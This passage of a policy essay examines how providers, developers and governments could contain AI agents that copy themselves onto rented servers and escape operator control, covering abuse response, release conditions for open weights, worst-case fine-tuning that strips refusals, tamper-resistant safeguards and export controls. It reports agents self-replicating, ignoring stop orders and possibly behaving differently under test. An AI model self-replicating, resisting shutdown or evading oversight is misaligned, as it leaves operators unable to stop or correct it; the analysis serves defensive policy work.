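2. Cut the machine's connections but keep its memory and disk, which may show where else the agent has gone.
3. Look for other machines with the same payment details or access keys.
4. Warn the owners of any machines the agent has contacted.

The deadline for these steps depends on how fast an agent could spread. At the 9% success rate of second-generation copies in the Palisade tests, a copy would need about 12 attempts to more than replace itself, which would take 6 to 12 hours. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate, it would need about three attempts, which would take 90 minutes to three hours. Real targets would be better defended than Palisade's, so a deadline of a few hours is probably cautious enough. Companies would have to answer abuse reports on weekends and holidays to meet it.

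If the agent had broken into a customer's machine, the customer would be a victim and might not know about the break-in. Server companies would therefore need contracts that let them isolate a machine before its owner agreed. None of this would work on computing networks that have no accountable operator, because there would be nobody to contact.

### Privacy and competition

In response to the privacy objection, Egan and Heim argue that a provider can check identities and count chip-hours without opening a customer's files. Some providers sell "confidential" machines that they cannot look inside. The argument is convincing for huge training runs, where the number of chip-hours is informative. Chip-hours indicate almost nothing about a one-chip agent, but monthly confirmation would still work because it requires only a person's name and contact details.

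Privacy is a harder problem for inference companies, which can't detect much without reading requests. They could limit automatic scans to tool requests and let staff see only the flagged ones, which would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. If storage sites kept a list of who downloaded which model, it could expose researchers or dissidents. Downloaders could instead sign up for warnings, though careless operators probably wouldn't.

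The competition objection is partly about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They would keep the burden low by checking only a handful of very large customers, but a duty meant to find agents on single chips can't be limited that way. One confirmation call costs far less than a bank's full investigation, but it would still burden a small server company more than Amazon or Microsoft.

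A customer can split its work between providers to avoid notice, as some bank customers split deposits. Providers could detect this by comparing records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors share, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. They also want other countries to adopt similar checks so that customers don't move abroad to avoid them.

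Model hosts could use a safety duty as a pretext to remove a rival's model. Gorwa and Veale suggest special standards for complaints, due process and transparency. An independent appeal would be particularly important if Nvidia owned the largest host.

Banks' experience also shows that rules need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators hardly enforced reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After one bank was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

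### The example company under these duties

The table follows the escape from the day the company downloaded its first model.

| Step | Duty | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The company downloads the model | The storage site tests popular models and warns people who downloaded them | Only if somebody had already found the flaw |
| The company fine-tunes it | The server company checks the identity of customers who train at frontier scale | No, because the company used only 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP |
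| The agent rents a second server | The server company confirms the order with a named person by phone | Yes, before there was a copy |
| The agent copies itself | The server company watches network traffic | Probably not |
| The copy keeps running | The server company asks for confirmation every month | Yes, within about a month |
| An employee reports the escape | The server company isolates the machine within a few hours | Yes, once she knew which company to call |

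The copying would be hard to spot among ordinary transfers of model files, because a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move the roughly 200 gigabytes of weights in under half an hour. The phone call would have worked even without the operator duties, since it doesn't depend on the company having set a spending limit or kept good logs.

If the company had used an inference provider instead of running its own copy of the model, closing one account would have stopped the agent on both servers, unless the agent had found another host. But the company would have had to send its correspondence and records to an outside firm, which may be why it downloaded the model.

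## Conditions on releasing model weights

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds the only copies, barring theft, and can still test or change the model, delay its release or keep it private. After publication, it can do little more than advise users. Governments could therefore set conditions on release, and some have begun to claim the power to do so. Most conditions that companies and governments have tried so far concern knowledge useful to attackers, not loss of control.

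### What the law asks before release

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, so their developers must assess the risks before publishing the weights. But the developers do this assessment themselves and don't need anyone's permission to publish.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. A company that had offered a model only through its own service would have to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights.

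The duty to publish a report has gaps. If the report comes out on the same day as the weights, nobody outside the company can object before the release. The report must include any assessments the developer made under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller frontier developer could apparently publish a report with no assessments. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and those criteria might exclude some releases.

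For very large developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and an independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the release. This emergency power is the bill's only means of blocking a release. To use it for that, the Secretary would have to know about the release beforehand, but the bill doesn't require developers to give advance notice.

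A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would prohibit covered developers from deploying a model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that complied could perhaps still release a model that did badly in the evaluation.

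### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general.

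In their study of worst-case fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues describe how the company tested this. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. Then they played the attacker:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.
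2. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked. The training data included laboratory protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it at a command line on hacking-competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's High capability level, and OpenAI released the original version.

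This method is much better than counting how often the published version refuses, because attackers remove refusals first. OpenAI also used its own best training techniques, which few outsiders could have matched. But the result will become outdated as fine-tuning gets cheaper. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, an attacker in 2028 could do for about $37,000 what cost $1 million in 2025, and could do far more with the full $1 million.

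Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss, so those models' worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores suggest. If so, gpt-oss added even less to what open models could already do, which supports OpenAI's decision to release it. But as a general rule, comparing a new model with existing open models would have the same weakness as Reflection's relative standard, because small increases add up over successive releases.

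#### A version for loss of control

OpenAI didn't run this kind of test for self-improvement, the tracked category closest to loss of control. Wallace and colleagues judged the model far from High in that category and doubted that a little more fine-tuning would get it there. But their judgement covered only one model, in 2025. By May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which has far fewer parameters, was copying itself in a third of the Palisade runs it didn't refuse.

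An equivalent test for loss of control would need two modified copies of the model. Testers would fine-tune one to be as good as possible at copying itself and keeping access to machines, to learn what a determined person could release. They would fine-tune the other on ordinary business records and give it the stop test suggested earlier for modified copies, in which a model has to halt partway through a task.

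If a model ignores a stop order with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about 3/p runs. In the table, each run is assumed to take 45 minutes on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour and can run a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B.

| Failure rate the test could detect | Runs | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
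| 1 in 100 | 300 | 225 | $225 to $450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 22,500 | $22,500 to $45,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2.25 million | $2.25 million to $4.5 million |

Most companies that train their own models could afford the tests in the middle row, but these would still miss rare failures. If 100,000 operators each stopped an agent once a month, a model that ignored one stop order in 10,000 would do so 120 times a year, though most of those operators could end the program another way. The tests would also cover only the situations that testers thought of, and a model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

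### Releasing in stages

A developer can also give access to a few people first and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. During those eleven days customers could use the model, but Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights.

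Delaying release helps against misuse because defenders can use the time to fix the flaws a model finds. It helps less against loss of control because nobody knows in advance which operators will be careless. The most useful stage would be a period when customers run agents on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch them. If 10,000 customers did so for a month and none of their agents escaped, the true escape rate would probably be below 3 per 10,000 customers a month, by the same arithmetic as before. That could still mean up to 30 escapes a month among 100,000 operators. The estimate assumes the developer would notice every escape, and it doesn't cover people who later fine-tune their own copies.

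The FRONTIER Act would make staged release fairly easy. Under the Act, sharing a model mainly for evaluation isn't deployment, so a preview for outside testers would need no transparency report. If a developer deployed a model confidentially for security reasons, it could send its report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut, and the two did about equally well on biology once neither refused to answer.

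Stronger filtering has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to different degrees. The baseline model's training data contained 550 billion tokens. The paper reported that filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

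That attack was small compared with those in the gpt-oss study. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half hours on a machine that sustains 10^15 operations a second. If such a machine rents for $3 an hour, a $1 million budget would buy about 100,000 times as much computing. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology.

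Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Agents usually have such tools, so filtering is a weaker safeguard for agents than for plain chatbots. Filtering helps least against loss of control. A developer could leave descriptions of how companies monitor their agents out of the training data, but an agent with web access could look them up.

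### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Some safeguards aim to make a model hard to alter even for someone who holds the weights. *Deep Ignorance* combined filtering with two of them. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce dangerous material. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave safely even when its internal signals are disturbed. The paper describes the version with its strongest filter and both methods as the most tamper-resistant available at the time.

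Claims that a safeguard survives fine-tuning need testing by people who want to break it. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their method, TAR, kept safeguards in place through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat TAR.

These methods mostly keep information from an attacker. To prevent a loss of control, a model would instead have to keep obeying its operator's instructions to stop. This behavior is harder to protect from deliberate tampering, because an attacker has to teach a filtered model a whole subject but might train away the behavior with a few thousand examples.

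Accidental damage should be easier to resist than a deliberate attack. The example company fine-tuned its model on 30 million tokens, a tenth as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* attack used, and none of it was aimed at a safeguard. It would be reasonable to require a developer to show that its model still stops on command after that much ordinary fine-tuning. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the gpt-oss study measured this.

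### Export controls

Export controls depend on who receives a technology and where. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied them to model weights, but only those of closed models, according to an article in Just Security. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, described the rule more cautiously in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* as a control the administration wasn't enforcing.

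On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. According to an article in Lawfare, the department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

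The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions when National Law Review described the episode in July. The department never published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The June order shows that an American authority can stop a company from distributing a model within a day, and the authority could presumably send a similar order to a company about to publish weights. But the June order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself. The day after it was issued, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and no order could have disabled the downloaded copies.

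Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". The June order suggests that the developer's servers are one chokepoint for a closed model. The clearest chokepoint for an open model is the moment before publication, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. After publication, governments have to target chips and hosting companies instead. Another 2026 article in Just Security doubts that old assumptions about where the chokepoints lie still help policymakers.

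Even when applied at the right point, an export control is poorly suited to preventing loss of control. An agent can escape from an American firm as easily as from a foreign one, but the June order, on paper, restricted only foreigners.

The FRONTIER Act would limit export orders of this kind. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's emergency power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could still argue that an export order rested on another ground, and the June letter reportedly relied partly on controls against military-intelligence uses.

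### The dispute over open weights

An industry letter defending open-weight models appeared in July 2026. The newsletter writer and safety critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, read it as a response to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also been meeting laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones.

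The June order, by which one government department kept most of the world from using Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, gave supporters of open weights their best example. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage the economies that build on American AI, and the American companies too. People who hold their own copy of a model don't face that risk. A licensing office would concentrate power further, because it could favour some developers or keep out a competitor in the name of safety.

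Some supporters also have money at stake. Mowshowitz attributes Jensen Huang's advocacy in Washington partly to Nvidia's commercial interests.

Mowshowitz thinks a law can't both let anyone publish any open model, whatever officials decide, and deal with catastrophic risks. He adds that the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover open models because nobody can build such a switch for them, so the models that are hardest to control are regulated least. The conflict he describes holds for a model that is dangerous enough by itself. It is less strict for accidental loss of control, because a spending limit or a phone call from a server company can stop some escaped agents, whichever model they run on.

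Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights but has not opposed open release as such. In an October 2024 post, *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, it argued that rules should follow measured risk and neither favour nor penalise open models. If tests showed that open weights created special risks, for example because anyone can fine-tune them, developers should have to address those risks. Such a rule would be neutral in form, but developers of open models would find it harder to satisfy because they can't rely on monitoring. The Just Security article that opposes export controls similarly argues that each model's own risk should determine how its developer releases it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in July that open source was an important part of the ecosystem and that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot".

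American courts may ultimately decide whether a system for licensing the release of model weights can stand. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court allowed states to require advance approval only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and went promptly before a judge.

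The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet part of that standard. The Secretary would have to justify a provisional order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But a court couldn't review the order until the Secretary replaced it with a final order, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional.

### Developers in other countries

Many of the most popular open models are Chinese. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handle about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. An American condition on release would not bind the developers of these models.

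A national rule on releasing weights would still have some effect. Government testers have put the leading open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, anyone could have abilities that Chinese open models might not match until months later. The rule could prevent that early access, but it probably couldn't keep those abilities out of open models for much longer than that.

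China may also restrict its own developers. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to a list of export-controlled technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model if any of these is true:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

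Exporters have had to register such transfers since the day of the announcement, even though the list is only a draft. The public could comment until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

The compute threshold alone would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October, as the largest were around 2 × 10^25. Four models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold, but a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is very broad, because it covers usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance, and names no ranking body. Reports differ on how the conditions combine. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal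 category of information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

The draft restricts open release less than the list suggests. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences. A company could then proceed as soon as it had registered. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. It is unclear when posting weights online counts as an export, although the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract.

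One of the ministry's stated aims is to keep AI under human control. But the form mainly covers details such as the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade, which wouldn't reveal whether a model resists shutdown.

China's draft covers weights and, according to Shivam, does not restrict customers who use a model through its developer's own service. America's June order did the opposite by cutting off such customers, and Biden's earlier rule exempted open weights. Weights are the better target for limiting loss of control, because a company that runs a model for its customers can still switch it off.

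### What a workable condition would need

For a condition on releasing model weights to work, a developer has to be able to tell before release whether it applies to its model. Somebody then has to run a test relevant to the danger, and an authority has to be able to refuse the release. The table shows how existing and proposed arrangements handle each requirement.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Test before release | Who can refuse |
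|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The provider's own evaluation | Nobody in advance |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 operations | A large developer's own assessment | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| Senate bill of 2025 | A high compute threshold | Federal evaluation | The law bars developers that don't comply |
| June 2026 export order | No published criteria | No published test | The Commerce Department |
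| China's draft list | Compute, parameters or ranking | No test of behaviour described | The licensing authorities, with automatic approval for open-source work |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss release | OpenAI's plan to publish | Worst-case fine-tuning | OpenAI |

The compute thresholds are too high to catch small models that could escape. A model with 27 billion active parameters, the size of Qwen3.6-27B, would stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless its developer trained it on more than about 62 trillion tokens. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would lower that limit to about 6 trillion tokens, well below the roughly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Regulators could use training compute to decide which developers must run a cheap test before publishing weights, and use the results to decide what happens next. Government testers should repeat a sample of the tests, because a company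 that wants to publish shouldn't be the only judge of its model.

The hardest choice is which test result should lead to a refusal. Refusing a model that is no more dangerous than one already on Hugging Face would achieve little. But if the limit is always ten percentage points above the best published model, a copying rate of 33% could rise to 83% after five releases. A rule could compare each model with published ones and also set a fixed ceiling, above which a developer couldn't publish even if its model were only slightly better than the last one.

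The authority would also need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and a court should be able to review its decisions quickly. If each of the 40 or so organisations that had a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024 released the weights of three models a year, the authority would review about ten a month. A small specialist office could probably handle several times that number.

Under such a rule, the developer of the example company's model would have fine-tuned a copy on ordinary business records and told it to stop. If the copy had tried to move to another server, the developer could have retrained the model or kept it private. The company would have been safer without hiring staff or doing paperwork. But the rule would not affect models that people have already downloaded, including Qwen3.6-27B.
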